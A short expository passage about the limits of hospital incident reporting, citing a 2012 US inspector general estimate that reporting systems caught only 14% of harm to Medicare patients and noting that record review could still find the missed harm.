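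Even a well-established reporting system may catch little of the harm that occurs. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Hospital administrators said that in most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought of the event as something to report. Promising not to punish those staff would have made little difference, but a reviewer reading the patients' records could still have found the harm.
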